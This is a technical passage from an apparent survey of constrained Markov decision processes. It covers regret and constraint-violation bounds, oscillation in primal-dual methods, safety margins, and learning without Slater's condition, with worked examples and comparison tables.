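The √K/d bound is large when π⁰ has little slack, even if some other policy has plenty. Zuo and Stradi therefore add a search phase, in an algorithm called MA-OPS. The algorithm computes an optimistic estimate of ζ and the policy that seems to achieve it, then evaluates that policy pessimistically. While the policy is still uncertain, the algorithm mixes it with π⁰ as in S-OPS. The search stops when a policy's certified slack is at least half the optimistic estimate, and hence at least ζ/2. S-OPS then runs with this policy in place of π⁰.

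The search needs on the order of 1/ζ² trajectories from the policies under test, leaving out factors of S, A and H. The estimated shortfalls add up to about the square root of that number, 1/ζ, and each unit of shortfall requires about 1/d episodes of π⁰ to offset it. The search therefore takes about 1/(dζ) episodes, and the total regret is of order

√K/ζ + 1/(dζ).

Zuo and Stradi write ρ for ζ and T for K, so in their notation this is √T/ρ + 1/(dρ). For ζ = 0.1, d = 0.001 and a million episodes, each term is 10,000. The earlier bound √K/d would be a million, which is no better than losing the maximum reward of 1 in every one-step episode.

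With factors of S and H included, the leading term of MA-OPS is H³S√(AK)/ζ. This is √H times the leading term of DOPE+ when d = ζ, and smaller than it once ζ exceeds d√H. With 10-step episodes, the search therefore gives a smaller leading term when some policy has more than about three times the slack of π⁰.

### The lower bound

No algorithm that keeps every episode feasible can improve on this dependence on K, d and ζ by more than logarithmic factors. Zuo and Stradi consider algorithms that, for every problem with given d and ζ, are feasible in all episodes with probability at least 1 − δ. Any such algorithm has regret of order at least

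√K/ζ + 1/(dζ)

on some problem, with probability at least 3/4 − 2δ. The theorem assumes d ≤ ζ ≤ 1/8, δ ≤ 1/16 and K ≥ 1/(dζ). The hard problems have just one step, one constraint and three actions.

The first term comes from a pair of worlds like the pair behind the sample bounds, in which a rewarding action reaches b exactly in World 1 and falls slightly short in World 2. If the gap is about 1/√K, K episodes are not enough to tell the worlds apart reliably. To stay feasible in World 2, the learner must then play less rewarding actions with probability at least order 1/(ζ√K) in each episode, and in World 1 this loses about √K/ζ in reward over K episodes.

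For the second term, suppose π⁰ always takes an action with slack d and no reward. The other two actions both have reward 1, but one has slack ζ and the other falls short of b by, say, 3ζ. The two worlds differ in which is which. Let x be the combined probability of the two rewarding actions. Adding the feasibility conditions for the two worlds gives

2(1 − x)d − 2xζ ≥ 0,

so x is at most d/(d + ζ). As long as the learner can't tell the worlds apart, it earns almost nothing when d is much smaller than ζ. It needs about 1/ζ² trials of the rewarding actions to tell them apart, but it can safely make only about d/ζ per episode. This takes about 1/(dζ) episodes, and each costs a constant amount of reward.

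Neither argument relies on rewards changing between episodes, so the same limits apply to the simpler setting of OptPess-LP and DOPE+. Their bounds are of order √K/d + 1/d² for d ≤ 1, which matches the limit only when d is comparable to ζ. The lower bound does not determine the best dependence on S, A and H.

The table gives the leading term of each regret bound, without constants and logarithms. For OptPess-PrimalDual, the learner knows that some policy has a slack of d.

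| Algorithm | Known feasible policy | Rewards | Leading term of regret | Constraint guarantee |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OptPess-LP | Yes | Fixed average | H³√(S³AK)/d | Feasible in every episode |
| DOPE | Yes | Fixed average | H³S√(AK)/d | Feasible in every episode |
| DOPE+ | Yes | Fixed average | H^2.5·S√(AK)/d | Feasible in every episode |
| S-OPS, improved analysis | Yes | Adversarial | H³S√(AK)/d | Feasible in every episode, counting the random draw |
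| MA-OPS | Yes | Adversarial | H³S√(AK)/ζ | Feasible in every episode, counting the random draw |
| OptPess-PrimalDual | No | Fixed average | H³√(S³AK)/d | Signed violation below a constant |
| Triple-Q | No | Fixed | H⁴√(SA)·K^0.8/ζ | Signed violation at most zero for very large K |
| CV-OPS | No | Adversarial | √K/min(ζ, ζ²), other factors omitted | Positive violation below a constant |

### From low regret to a near-optimal policy

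When average rewards are fixed, a learner with low regret can also return a good policy at the end, the uniform mixture of π₁, …, π_K. The mixture's expected reward falls short of R* by the regret divided by K, so if the regret is at most G√K, the mixture is ε-optimal once K ≥ G²/ε². The mixture satisfies the constraint if all K policies do.

To return a single policy, the learner can draw one of its policies at random. When every policy is feasible, none earns more than R*, so no policy's loss is negative. If the average loss is ε/10, at most a tenth of the policies can have a loss above ε, so the drawn policy is ε-optimal with probability at least 90%. This argument fails when some policies are infeasible, because their rewards can exceed R* and offset other policies' large losses in the average.

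If an algorithm only bounds its total signed violation by some V, as OptPess-PrimalDual does, the mixture can miss the threshold by at most V/K. This shortfall shrinks faster than the reward error but may not be zero. The learner can remove it by raising the threshold by V/K in advance, which lowers the reward by at most HV/(Kd).

For DOPE+, the leading regret term converts to about H⁵S²A/(d²ε²) episodes. Liu, Li and Yang prove a corresponding rate of H⁵SA/(ζ²ε²) when only the returned policy has to be feasible. Both grow as 1/ε², and they differ by a factor of S if π⁰ has nearly the maximum slack. The second term of the DOPE+ regret, H⁵S³A/d² for d ≤ 1, adds about H⁵S³A/(d²ε) episodes, which is more than the leading term contributes when ε is above 1/S.

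## When violations cancel across policies

Primal-dual algorithms alternate between improving a policy (the primal variable) and adjusting a Lagrange multiplier (the dual variable). They are popular in practice because each step takes far less computation than solving a linear program. But their policies tend to oscillate, so the average constraint value can meet the threshold b while many individual policies miss it.

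### Why the policies oscillate

After each episode, a basic primal-dual algorithm updates the multiplier by

λ ← max(0, λ + η(b − C(π))),

where η is the step size. The multiplier rises after a shortfall and falls after slack.

In the one-step problem, the risky action has reward 1 and constraint signal 0, the safe action has reward 0 and constraint signal 1, and b = 1/2. The optimal multiplier is λ* = 1. The best policy always takes the risky action when the multiplier is below λ* and always takes the safe action when it is above λ*. Suppose the learner plays the best policy for the current multiplier, with η = 0.4 and a starting multiplier of 0.9.

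| Episode | Multiplier | Policy | Constraint return | Next multiplier |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.9 | Always risky | 0 | 1.1 |
| 2 | 1.1 | Always safe | 1 | 0.9 |
| 3 | 0.9 | Always risky | 0 | 1.1 |

The pattern repeats forever. The average constraint return over each pair of episodes is 1/2, but every second policy misses the threshold by 1/2. A smaller step size would keep the multiplier closer to 1, but the policies would still jump between the two extremes.

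Changing the policy gradually does not solve the problem. Let p be the probability of the risky action, and suppose the learner adds η(1 − λ) to ln(p/(1−p)) after each episode, which is the usual gradual update. Then p rises whenever the multiplier λ is below 1, and λ rises whenever p is above 1/2, so p peaks when λ rises to its correct value of 1. If η = 0.01 and the learner starts with p = 1/2 and λ = 0, p swings between about 0.1 and 0.9, and each cycle takes about 1,400 episodes.

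The multiplier climbs from 0 to about 2 in each cycle. Each unit of shortfall raises it by 0.01, so the shortfalls in one cycle add up to about 200, or 0.14 per episode on average. The multiplier is at least η times the signed sum (total shortfall minus total surplus so far). So if the multiplier never exceeds 2, the signed sum never exceeds 2/η, which is of order √K when η is of order 1/√K. But the positive violation, which counts only the shortfalls, grows in proportion to K.

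A safety margin does not stop the oscillation. If the learner in the table raises the threshold to 0.6, it still plays "always risky" in about 40% of episodes. Ding and colleagues prove that with a margin, their natural policy gradient method reaches zero violation after about 1/ε² iterations, but only when the violation is averaged over its policies.

### What a feasible mixture is worth

The uniform mixture of all these policies is feasible in expectation. How useful that is depends on how often the user draws a policy from it. If a manufacturer draws one policy for each device it sells, half the devices always take the risky action. The constraint holds on average over the devices, which may be enough for a shared power budget but is little help to someone who owns one device.

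If the user draws a new policy before every run, the long-run average meets the threshold, but single runs can still vary widely. Suppose a run repeats the one-step choice 100 times, with b = 50 and no discounting. The mixture gives a constraint total of either 0 or 100. A policy that randomises equally at every step has the same expected total, 50, but falls below 40 in only about 2% of runs.

The user can turn the mixture into one stationary policy with the same expected returns by averaging the occupancy measures of all K policies and applying the recovery formula from the linear program. In each state, the new policy averages the K policies' action probabilities, weighted by how often each policy visits that state.

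Averaging the action probabilities without these weights can violate the constraint. Suppose one policy always enters a room and takes an action there with signal 1. The other never enters, but would take an action with signal 0 there. The mixture has a constraint return of 1/2. A policy with the plain averages enters half the time and, once inside, takes the action with signal 1 half the time, so its constraint return is 1/4.

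A learner that does not know the dynamics can compute the occupancy measures in an estimated model if its safety margin covers the estimation error for the merged policy. This works for small state spaces. With a neural network policy and a very large state space, the learner usually cannot compute occupancy measures, and running the mixture instead would require storing many old policies.

### Damping the oscillation

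An alternative is to make the policies themselves converge. An algorithm has last-iterate convergence if the reward loss and the shortfall of its current policy both go to zero. Ding, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Last-Iterate Convergent Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Methods for Constrained MDPs*, prove this for two algorithms that update the policy and the multiplier simultaneously. The first adds regularisation to the Lagrangian, which becomes

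L(π,λ) + τ(entropy of π + λ²/2),

where τ is a small positive number and the entropy measures how random the policy is. The policy maximises this expression while the multiplier minimises it, so the new terms discourage nearly deterministic policies and large multipliers. The multiplier's update is now

λ ← (1 − ητ)λ + η(b − C(π)),

kept between 0 and an upper limit. The factor 1 − ητ gradually removes the effect of old violations, and the entropy term has a similar effect on the policy. In the one-step example with η = τ = 0.01, small swings shrink tenfold in roughly 26,000 episodes.

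But the policy converges to a slightly infeasible point, because the multiplier stops changing only when the shortfall equals τλ, which is positive whenever λ is. The policy in the example settles at p = 0.596 with τ = 0.1 and at p = 0.51 with τ = 0.01. A smaller τ reduces this error but also weakens the damping.

The second algorithm of Ding and colleagues uses optimistic gradients, which extrapolate from recent gradients to anticipate the next one. It needs no regularisation. Its error shrinks by a constant factor per iteration, but that factor depends on the problem, so convergence can still be slow. Both results assume the algorithm can compute the exact returns of each policy.

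Müller and colleagues extend the regularised method to any number of constraints. With exact returns, they prove that each policy after about 1/ε¹⁰ iterations loses at most ε in reward and misses each threshold by at most ε. The exponent is large because the settings have to satisfy several requirements at once. τ is of order ε², the limit on the multiplier is of order 1/ε, and the step size has to be of order ε⁶ to keep the policy close to the regularised solution. (Their convergence lemma seems to allow 1/ε⁸ up to logarithmic factors, which is still far too slow to be practical.)

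With optimistic estimates added to handle unknown dynamics, the positive violation and the positive part of the regret both provably grow at most as K^0.93 over K episodes. This was the first such result for a primal-dual algorithm, and it rules out oscillations that never shrink. However, the bound on average violation shrinks only as K^(−1/14), so reducing it tenfold takes about 10¹⁴ times as many episodes.

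The method does better in simulation than this bound suggests. Müller and colleagues generated a random CMDP with five states, five actions and five steps, and made the constraint signal close to one minus the reward so that the two conflict. The ordinary primal-dual algorithm kept violating the constraint, while the regularised version's oscillations died down. Changing the ordinary algorithm's step size changed the speed of its oscillations but did not make them smaller, as in the one-step example. The ordinary algorithm looked better on the signed measures. The researchers tuned the regularised algorithm's settings because the theorem's settings would have needed many more episodes to show a benefit.

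### Pricing each shortfall separately

Efroni, Mannor and Pirotta had already achieved positive violation of order √K, but by solving a linear program in every episode. Stradi, Marchesi and colleagues (2024), in *Optimal Strong Regret and Violation in Constrained MDPs via Policy Optimization*, achieve the same rate with a primal-dual algorithm. The multiplier no longer keeps a running total. In each episode it takes one of two values: 0 if the current policy appears to meet the threshold under optimistic estimates, and

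U = (H + 1)/ζ

if it does not. Here H is the episode length and ζ the Slater constant, which the algorithm takes as an input. Slack in one episode therefore cannot reduce the price of a shortfall in another.

This works because U is slightly above H/ζ, the upper bound on the optimal multiplier, so violating the constraint never pays. Ignoring estimation errors, a policy πₖ with shortfall xₖ has a loss, after paying the penalty, of

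R* − R(πₖ) + Uxₖ ≥ xₖ/ζ.

This loss is never negative, so losses from different episodes cannot cancel. The algorithm keeps their sum at most of order G√K/ζ, where G depends on the size of the problem. The sum of the shortfalls is then at most of order G√K, because the two factors of ζ cancel. The sum of the positive reward losses is at most of order G√K/ζ.

The combined reward r + λc can change abruptly between episodes, so the learner needs a policy update that works when rewards change arbitrarily. Stradi and colleagues use an existing algorithm for such problems. It updates each state's action probabilities separately, without optimising over occupancy measures.

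The policy still moves back and forth across the threshold, but the step size now controls how far. In the one-step example, ζ = 1/2, so U = 4. With the gradual update, known signals and η = 0.01, the policy eventually crosses the threshold about once every four episodes, by at most 0.0025. With η of order 1/√K, this gives a positive violation of order √K.

The constants in the general bound are large. For one constraint, G is of order H³X√A, where X is the number of states, counting a state separately at each step. With 20 states per step, A = 5 and H = 10, and ignoring numerical factors and logarithms, the bound on the average violation takes about two billion episodes to fall below 10, which is the largest possible shortfall.

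### Changing constraints and unknown features

The results so far assume small state spaces, and rewards and constraint signals whose averages are fixed. *Rate-Optimal Algorithm for Adversarial Linear CMDPs* (Yu, Wei and Lee, 2026) allows both the rewards and the constraint signals to change arbitrarily from one episode to the next. The dynamics are fixed but unknown, and the dynamics, rewards and constraint signals are all linear in d known features of each state-action pair. The benchmark is the best single policy that satisfies the constraint in every episode.

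Their algorithm does keep a running total, but only of the estimated shortfalls. Slack does not reduce it. Instead, the algorithm subtracts a small amount in every episode, chosen so that the total stays under control without hiding much violation. The multiplier grows exponentially with this total, and the algorithm applies it only in episodes with an estimated shortfall. Regret and positive violation are both of order

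√(d³H⁴K) + √(dH⁵K) + d³H⁴,

up to logarithmic factors. For adversarial rewards and linear features, the best earlier rate was K^(3/4), and that bound was for the signed violation. The new bounds also hold when no policy is strictly feasible. However, the learner has to see the complete reward and constraint functions after each episode, including their values for actions it did not take. A robot that learns about a collision only by having one does not get this information.

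The features may also be unknown. *Primal-Dual Representation Learning for Low-Rank Constrained MDPs* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studies a learner that must find d useful features from data. In each episode, its algorithm for positive violation computes a policy for each of a series of increasing multipliers. It picks the first policy whose constraint return reaches the threshold under a pessimistic estimate. If none passes before the multiplier reaches K^(1/4), it picks the last candidate anyway, so some policies may be infeasible.

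Learning the features requires exploratory actions, and the rates depend on whether regret and violation include them. For the policies that the algorithm returns, regret is of order K^(3/4) and positive violation is of order √K when all the auxiliary actions are uniformly random. If the learner has to deploy the exploratory policies, the best balance in the paper gives order K^(7/8) for both. With K = 1,000,000 episodes, √K is 1,000, while K^(7/8) is about 178,000. The K^(7/8) rate matters more for a robot that learns on real hardware, but it still omits some of the steps needed to reach the states where exploration begins.

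Zhou and colleagues also assume a strictly feasible policy, a finite set of candidate models that includes the true one, and a technical condition on the gaps between estimated action values. They state that their bounds do not imply safety in each episode.

### Controller selection in simulation

*Cancellation-Free Constrained SquareCB for Safe Controller Selection* (Pandit, Ganguly and Ghosh, 2026) tests how much cancellation matters in two control tasks. Before each episode, the learner observes the conditions and chooses one of several ready-made controllers, which then runs for the whole episode. This is a contextual bandit, a problem with one decision per episode and no dynamics to learn, so the experiments do not test exploration in a full CMDP.

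Their algorithm recomputes the multiplier from its current estimates in every episode. If the constraint already appears to hold, the multiplier is 0. Otherwise, it searches for the smallest multiplier, up to 2/ζ, that brings the estimated constraint return up to the threshold. If the return jumps past the threshold at that multiplier, the algorithm mixes the policies on either side of the jump to meet the threshold exactly.

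In the first task, a simulated quadrotor must reach a height of one metre under random disturbances. The learner sees the start state and payload mass, drawn from 600 cases, and picks one of six controllers. Faster controllers track the target better but overshoot it more. The average overshoot may be at most 1.75 cm, so b = −1.75 when the constraint signal is minus the overshoot. The average overshoot is about 2.0 cm if the learner ignores the constraint and 0.44 cm if it makes the most cautious choice.

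The second task is to choose one of eight daily thermostat schedules for a simulated building, given the weather forecast. The aim is to save energy while keeping average discomfort, measured in kelvin-hours outside the range of 21 to 25.5 °C, at or below 10 per day. Ignoring comfort gives about 35.

Pandit and colleagues compared their algorithm with a primal-dual method and a virtual-queue method, both of which set the multiplier from past signed violations. They tuned all three on separate random seeds and averaged results over ten runs, each with 200,000 episodes for the quadrotor or 50,000 for the building. The new algorithm's positive violation was 6 to 9 times lower. On the quadrotor, its total reward loss (counting only positive losses) was 57, compared with 94 for the primal-dual method and 88 for the virtual queue. On the building, it had the lowest loss from about episode 7,000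 on.

Much of the difference on the quadrotor arose in the early episodes. The other two methods started with a multiplier of zero and took about 10,000 episodes to settle, accumulating more than half of their violation in that time. The new algorithm settled within 1,000 episodes. Even after settling, the older methods' policies crossed the threshold about 4 times as often as the new algorithm's on the quadrotor and 9 times as often on the building.

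The upper limit on the multiplier has to exceed λ*. On the building, where λ* was 0.31, a limit of 0.1 left discomfort near 29 kelvin-hours for the whole run. Limits of 5 and 10 brought discomfort very close to 10 kelvin-hours within about 2,500 episodes. In the corresponding quadrotor test, the average overshoot after 20,000 episodes was 1.755 cm, still slightly above the allowed amount.

### Getting one feasible policy

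That small remaining excess is consistent with the theory, because a positive violation of order √K means only that the average shortfall shrinks towards zero.

Müller and colleagues point out that a margin can make most episodes exactly feasible. Suppose the learner raises the threshold by Δ and its positive violation of the raised threshold is at most G√K. A policy that misses the original threshold b misses the raised one by more than Δ, so at most G√K/Δ policies can miss b. Choosing Δ = K^(−1/4) limits them to a fraction G/K^(1/4) of all episodes. With G = 1 and 100 million episodes, the margin is 0.01 and at most 1% of the policies are infeasible. The margin also reduces the reward by up to HΔ/ζ per episode, so the regret bound grows from order √K to order K^(3/4).

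The same count can yield a single policy without last-iterate convergence. One can run the algorithm of Stradi and colleagues with a fixed margin of Δ = εζ/(2H), which reduces reward by at most ε/2, until at most 5% of its policies fail to meet b and at most 5% lose more than another ε/2. A policy drawn at random from the run is then feasible and ε-optimal with probability at least 90%. Bounds that let violations cancel across policies would not be enough to guarantee this. The number of episodes grows as 1/(ε²ζ²), as in the best bounds for a returned policy, but with worse factors of H and the number of states.

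A margin also works with last-iterate convergence. In the one-step example with τ = 0.01, the regularised method converges to p = 0.51. Raising the threshold by 0.011 moves it to about p = 0.499, which is feasible and loses only 0.001 in reward. In general, the learner raises the threshold by Δ and runs the method until the last policy falls short of the raised threshold by at most Δ, so that policy meets the original threshold. Ding and colleagues state that both of their last-iterate methods can achieve zero violation this way.

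A single policy can be both ε-optimal and feasible, but the known rates for this approach are slow. With exact returns, Müller and colleagues' bound is about (H/(εζ))¹⁰ iterations. With unknown dynamics, the bound on the last policy's error after K episodes shrinks as K^(−1/14), so the number of episodes needed to guarantee error ε grows as 1/ε¹⁴, compared with 1/ε⁵ for Triple-Q's mixture.

For a small CMDP, it is simpler to estimate the dynamics, raise the threshold and solve the linear program once, which gives a single stationary policy. Last-iterate methods are more useful when the state space is too large for this. But function approximation then adds its own error, and the guarantee of Ding and colleagues for large state spaces holds only up to that error. More data may not reduce the error, so the margin has to cover it permanently. If the error in the constraint return exceeds ζ,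 no feasible margin is large enough.

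## When no policy is strictly feasible

If ζ = 0, some policy reaches the threshold b but none exceeds it. No fixed number of samples is enough for a learner to guarantee both an ε-optimal reward and exact feasibility in every such problem.

If such a problem has a single constraint, its feasible policies are exactly those that maximise C. A constraint that allows no unsafe steps is a natural example.

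### The two worlds without slack

In the two worlds from the sample bounds above, the good action falls short of b by η in World 2 only. Suppose the safe action's constraint signal is now exactly b. A policy that takes the good action with probability w still gets reward w in both worlds, but its constraint return is now b in World 1 and b − wη in World 2.

An ε-optimal policy needs w ≥ 1 − ε in World 1, but only w = 0 is feasible in World 2. With ζ = 0, these requirements conflict for every η > 0, whereas with ζ > 0 they conflict only if η exceeds roughly ζε.

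As before, with b = 1/2, a learner that succeeds with probability at least 1 − δ in both worlds needs at least ln(1/(4δ))/(2η²) samples of the good action, so no fixed sample size is enough for every η. With δ = 0.05, a million samples are too few when η is below about 0.0009, and a trillion are too few when it is below about 0.0000009. The bound holds even if the learner knows both rewards, the safe action's signal and the fact that ζ = 0.

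Letting the learner decide when to stop sampling does not help. It must eventually stop in World 1, and if it stops after m samples on average, it cannot reliably distinguish World 1 from a World 2 with η far below 1/√m.

The underlying problem is that when ζ = 0, the best feasible reward jumps from 1 at η = 0 to 0 for every positive η, so an arbitrarily small error in the dynamics can change it by its full range. When ζ is positive, the best reward in World 2 is ζ/(ζ + η), which approaches 1 as η shrinks.

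### Why a safety margin cannot help

A learner's safety margin Δ can be at most ζ, so when no policy is strictly feasible, no policy meets the raised threshold b + Δ.

The estimated model may still contain a policy that appears to reach b + Δ. Since the policy's true return is at most b, the estimate must be too high by at least Δ, which is the kind of error the margin was meant to cover. The planner therefore finds a solution only if some estimation error is at least as large as the margin, in which case the margin is too small to guarantee feasibility.

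### Giving up one requirement at a time

The impossibility argument assumes that the learner does not know the constraint returns, that one sample size must work for every problem, and that the policy must be both exactly feasible and near-optimal. Dropping any one of these assumptions can make the problem solvable.

A learner that knows the dynamics and the constraint signals but not the rewards can compute the feasible set exactly, even at ζ = 0. It only has to estimate the rewards, which takes on the order of 1/ε² samples. Partial knowledge can also be enough. If the learner knows that any shortfall of the good action would be at least 0.01, it can tell the two worlds apart with about 27,000 samples and a 5% chance of error in each.

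Alternatively, the number of samples could depend on the problem. Suppose the learner draws n samples and takes the good action if its average signal is at least b − √(ln n / n), and the safe action otherwise. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on the error of an average, it chooses correctly in World 1 with probability at least 1 − 1/n². The same is true in World 2 once the tolerance √(ln n / n) is at most η/2, which takes about 73 million samples for η = 0.001. So the learner eventually chooses correctly in every such problem, but it can never tell whether it has drawn enough samples.

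With several constraints, even this weaker guarantee can fail. Suppose a sensor transmits with probability p, uses 0.8 units of power per transmission and delivers 80% of the messages it transmits. If average power use may be at most 1/2 and average deliveries must be at least 1/2, only p = 0.625 is feasible. A learner that must estimate the power use and delivery rate from random data will almost never choose exactly 0.625.

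If a violation of up to ε is acceptable, the relaxed guarantee of Vaswani and colleagues still holds at ζ = 0, because it does not depend on ζ.

The learner could also give up on near-optimal reward and return a policy it already knows to be feasible. In the example, this policy takes the safe action, which loses all the reward in World 1. A learner that knows no feasible policy cannot guarantee even feasibility. If one of two actions has signal b and the other has b − η, the only feasible policy is to always take the action with signal b, and for small η the learner cannot tell which action that is.

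The problem is worse if every episode of learning must be feasible, because the learner cannot try the good action. Any positive probability of taking it violates the constraint in World 2. So the learner earns nothing in World 1, even if the only alternative it has to rule out is η = 1/2, which would take about a dozen samples from a simulator.

### Small total violation without Slater's condition

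A learner that acts in episodes can still keep both its regret and its positive violation at order √K when ζ = 0. It cannot reduce the violation below that order without giving up low regret. If η is about 1/√K, K episodes are barely enough to tell World 1 from World 2. Low regret in World 1 requires taking the good action in most episodes, so the learner also takes it often in World 2, where the shortfalls add up to order ηK = √K. For positive ζ, *Learning Adversarial MDPs with Stochastic Hard Constraints* proves a related trade-off, in which an algorithm whose violation grows more slowly than √K must have regret of order at least √K/ζ on some problem.

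Many primal-dual analyses use Slater's condition to bound the multiplier. *Beyond Slater's Condition in Online CMDPs with Stochastic and Adversarial Constraints* (Stradi, Chiefari and colleagues, 2026) uses no multiplier. Its algorithm, WC-OPS, maintains a set of candidate policies that changes as data accumulates.

Before each episode, WC-OPS estimates the constraint signal of each state-action pair and adds an allowance for estimation error. This allowance shrinks like 1/√N after N visits to the pair. The algorithm then forms a candidate set of every occupancy measure that reaches the threshold with these optimistic signals under some plausible dynamics. Staying within this set, it moves a small step from its previous policy towards higher estimated reward.

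With high probability, the set always contains every truly feasible policy. It is therefore never empty, even at ζ = 0, and always includes the best feasible policy, as the regret bound requires. OptPess-LP, by contrast, uses pessimistic estimates and needs slack before it can certify any policy. WC-OPS may play infeasible policies, but the estimation errors along their trajectories bound their shortfalls, and these errors sum to order √K.

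World 2 shows where the √K comes from. Ignoring logarithms, a learner that already knows the safe action's signal takes the good action until the allowance falls to about η, after about 1/η² episodes. Each of these episodes has a shortfall of η, so the total shortfall is about 1/η, and at most ηK. The worst case is η = 1/√K, where 1/η and ηK both equal √K.

This guarantee assumes that a feasible policy exists and that the average constraint signals are fixed. The rewards may change arbitrarily, and the learner observes only what happens along its own trajectory. The regret bound is of order HX²√(AK) and the positive-violation bound is of order HX√(AK), where X is the number of states, counting a state separately at each step.

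Before WC-OPS, the optimistic linear program of Efroni, Mannor and Pirotta achieved regret and positive violation of order √K without Slater's condition, for fixed average rewards. SV-OPS, from *Learning Adversarial MDPs with Stochastic Hard Constraints*, extends this to changing rewards, and its regret bound is smaller than that of WC-OPS by a factor of X. The main advance of WC-OPS is that the same algorithm also handles constraints that change between episodes.

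In simulations with fixed averages, WC-OPS had about the same regret as the optimistic linear program and less than a primal-dual method that relies on Slater's condition. Its constraint violation was clearly lower than theirs in one test and similar in another.

When ζ is positive, a margin can turn a bound on positive violation into an exactly feasible policy. This is impossible when no policy is strictly feasible, so any particular policy may still be infeasible even though the average shortfall goes to zero.

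### Keeping a multiplier under control without slack

Yu, Lee and Lee (2026), in *Constrained Online Convex Optimization without Slater's Condition*, do keep a multiplier. In each of T rounds of their problem, the learner picks a point from a convex set and then sees that round's loss and constraint functions. There are no states or dynamics. The losses may change arbitrarily, while the constraint functions are independent draws from a fixed distribution. The learner competes with the best point that satisfies the constraint on average.

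Algorithms of this type keep a running total Q of past shortfalls and give the constraint more weight as Q grows. If there is slack, a large Q eventually pushes the learner to points that exceed the threshold, and Q falls again. An earlier algorithm that relies on this effect has a violation bound of order √T/ζ, which becomes useless as ζ approaches zero.

The new algorithm instead subtracts a positive amount Rₜ in each round:

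Q ← Q + (shortfall in round t) − Rₜ.

Since Q starts at zero, the total signed violation equals the final Q plus the sum of all the Rₜ. Larger subtractions limit the constraint's weight, but they also leave more of the violation out of Q. The algorithm therefore subtracts more when the current weight is large compared with earlier weights. This gives expected regret of order √T and expected signed violation of order √T log T, and similar bounds hold with high probability.

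For these stochastic constraints, the result is weaker than that of WC-OPS in that rounds with slack can offset shortfalls. It also does not address unknown dynamics, unlike the algorithm of Yu and colleagues for linear CMDPs, which uses a similar subtraction. Earlier methods for linear CMDPs without Slater's condition either required too much computation or had slower rates.

### Constraints that change between episodes

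The choice of benchmark matters much more if the constraint signals can change arbitrarily. Stradi and colleagues cite a 2009 theorem by Mannor, Tsitsiklis and Yu, which shows that no learner can guarantee both sublinear violation and sublinear regret against the best policy that satisfies the constraint on average over the whole run.

A one-step example with b = 1/2 shows why. The safe action always has reward 0 and signal 1/2. During the first half of the K episodes, the good action has reward 1 and signal 0. During the second half, its reward is 0, and its signal is either always 1 or always 0.

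If the later signal is 1, always taking the good action satisfies the constraint on average and earns K/2. To keep its regret low, the learner must therefore take the good action in nearly all of the first K/2 episodes. But if the later signal is 0, doing so leaves a violation of almost K/4, and no action has slack to offset it.

The conflict disappears if the benchmark must satisfy the constraint in every episode. The policy that always takes the good action is then no longer a valid benchmark, so the learner can act safely without incurring regret. Against this weaker benchmark, Yu, Lee and Lee bound the regret by order √T and the positive violation by order √T log T.

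Bounds that do not depend on the slack ζ are especially useful when an adversary chooses the constraints, because the adversary can make ζ arbitrarily small. *An Optimistic Algorithm for online CMDPS with Anytime Adversarial Constraints* (2025) makes this point and gives bounds of order √K on regret and violation without assuming Slater's condition.

WC-OPS instead uses a lower reward target. If the signals are scaled to lie between −1 and 1, with a threshold of zero, and some safe policy has a signal of at least ρ at every step of every episode, then a mixture can follow the safe policy with probability 1/(1 + ρ) and the policy with the highest unconstrained reward otherwise. The safe policy contributes an expected surplus of ρ/(1 + ρ) per step, which is enough to offset the largest possible expected shortfall from the other policy.

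This mixture earns at least a fraction ρ/(1 + ρ) of the best unconstrained reward, and WC-OPS matches that fraction up to a regret of order √K. For ρ = 0.1, the fraction is about 9%. For ρ = 0, it is zero, so the bound guarantees no reward, although the signed violation is still at most of order √K.

WC-OPS does not need to know in advance whether the average signals are fixed. It weights all past observations equally as long as its total violation is small enough to be explained by random error. If the violation grows beyond that, it gives recent observations more weight.

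### Slack too small to use

A positive ζ makes exact feasibility possible in principle, but helps little if it is far below the learner's estimation error. The table gives the minimum number of samples of the good action in the two-world problem with b = 1/2 and ε = δ = 0.05.

| Slater constant ζ | Smallest conflicting gap η | Minimum samples |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1 | 0.0053 | 29,000 |
| 0.01 | 0.00053 | 2.9 million |
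| 0.001 | 0.000053 | 290 million |
| 0.0001 | 0.0000053 | 29 billion |
| 0 | Any positive gap | No finite number is enough |

With a million samples, no learner can give the strict guarantee for all problems with ζ below about 0.017, so it has no more of a guarantee at ζ = 0.001 than at ζ = 0. Longer horizons require even more samples. With γ = 0.99, ε = 1 and ζ = 0.05, the strict rate of Vaswani and colleagues is about four trillion samples per state-action pair, ignoring constants and logarithms.

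The learner may also be unable to find out that the slack is this small. The search phase of CV-OPS looks only for slack, ignoring reward, and can take on the order of 1/ζ⁴ episodes, which is 100 million times a large constant when ζ = 0.01. If ζ = 0, the search may never end, and the learner cannot tell whether it is slow or will never succeed.

Wei and colleagues' guarantee for Triple-Q requires a number of episodes that grows as 1/ζ⁵. In the earlier example, reducing ζ from 0.1 to 0.01 raises that number from about 10³² to about 10³⁷.

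The predecessor of WC-OPS has regret and signed violation of order √K/ζ² or K^(3/4), whichever is smaller. The K^(3/4) bound does not need Slater's condition, and slack improves on it only if ζ exceeds K^(−1/8), which is about 0.18 for a million episodes and 0.1 for 100 million.

If the threshold is a design choice, lowering it slightly may be the best solution. Replacing b with b − τ raises the Slater constant from ζ to ζ + τ. Suppose a robot needs an average charge of 20%, but its designer has set the threshold at 25%, the highest average any policy can reach. Lowering the threshold to 23% gives the learner two percentage points of slack, and any policy that meets the new threshold still keeps the average charge above 20%. If the robot does need 25%, the designer has to accept either a small possible violation or the reward of a policy already known to be feasible.

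## Other kinds of constraint and restricted sets of policies

When some policy's constraint value exceeds the threshold b, a small safety margin reduces the reward only slightly because the decision-maker can mix that policy into the optimal one. This requires that the decision-maker be free to randomise and that the constraint value of a mixture be at least the average of its components' values. If either condition fails, a tiny margin can eliminate all the reward, and even finding a feasible policy can be computationally hard, although the dynamics are known.

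### Concave constraints

An expected return is linear in the occupancy measure x, so the return of a mixture is exactly the average of the returns being mixed. The argument doesn't require linearity, and Bai and colleagues (2023) allow any concave functions of x, meaning functions whose value at the average of two points is at least the average of their values at those points. One example is the entropy of the state frequencies, which is high when a policy visits the states evenly.

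Suppose the constraint is h(x) ≥ b with h concave, x* is optimal, and some occupancy measure y has h(y) ≥ b + ζ. Then

h((1 − Δ/ζ)x* + (Δ/ζ)y) ≥ (1 − Δ/ζ)h(x*) + (Δ/ζ)h(y) ≥ b + Δ,

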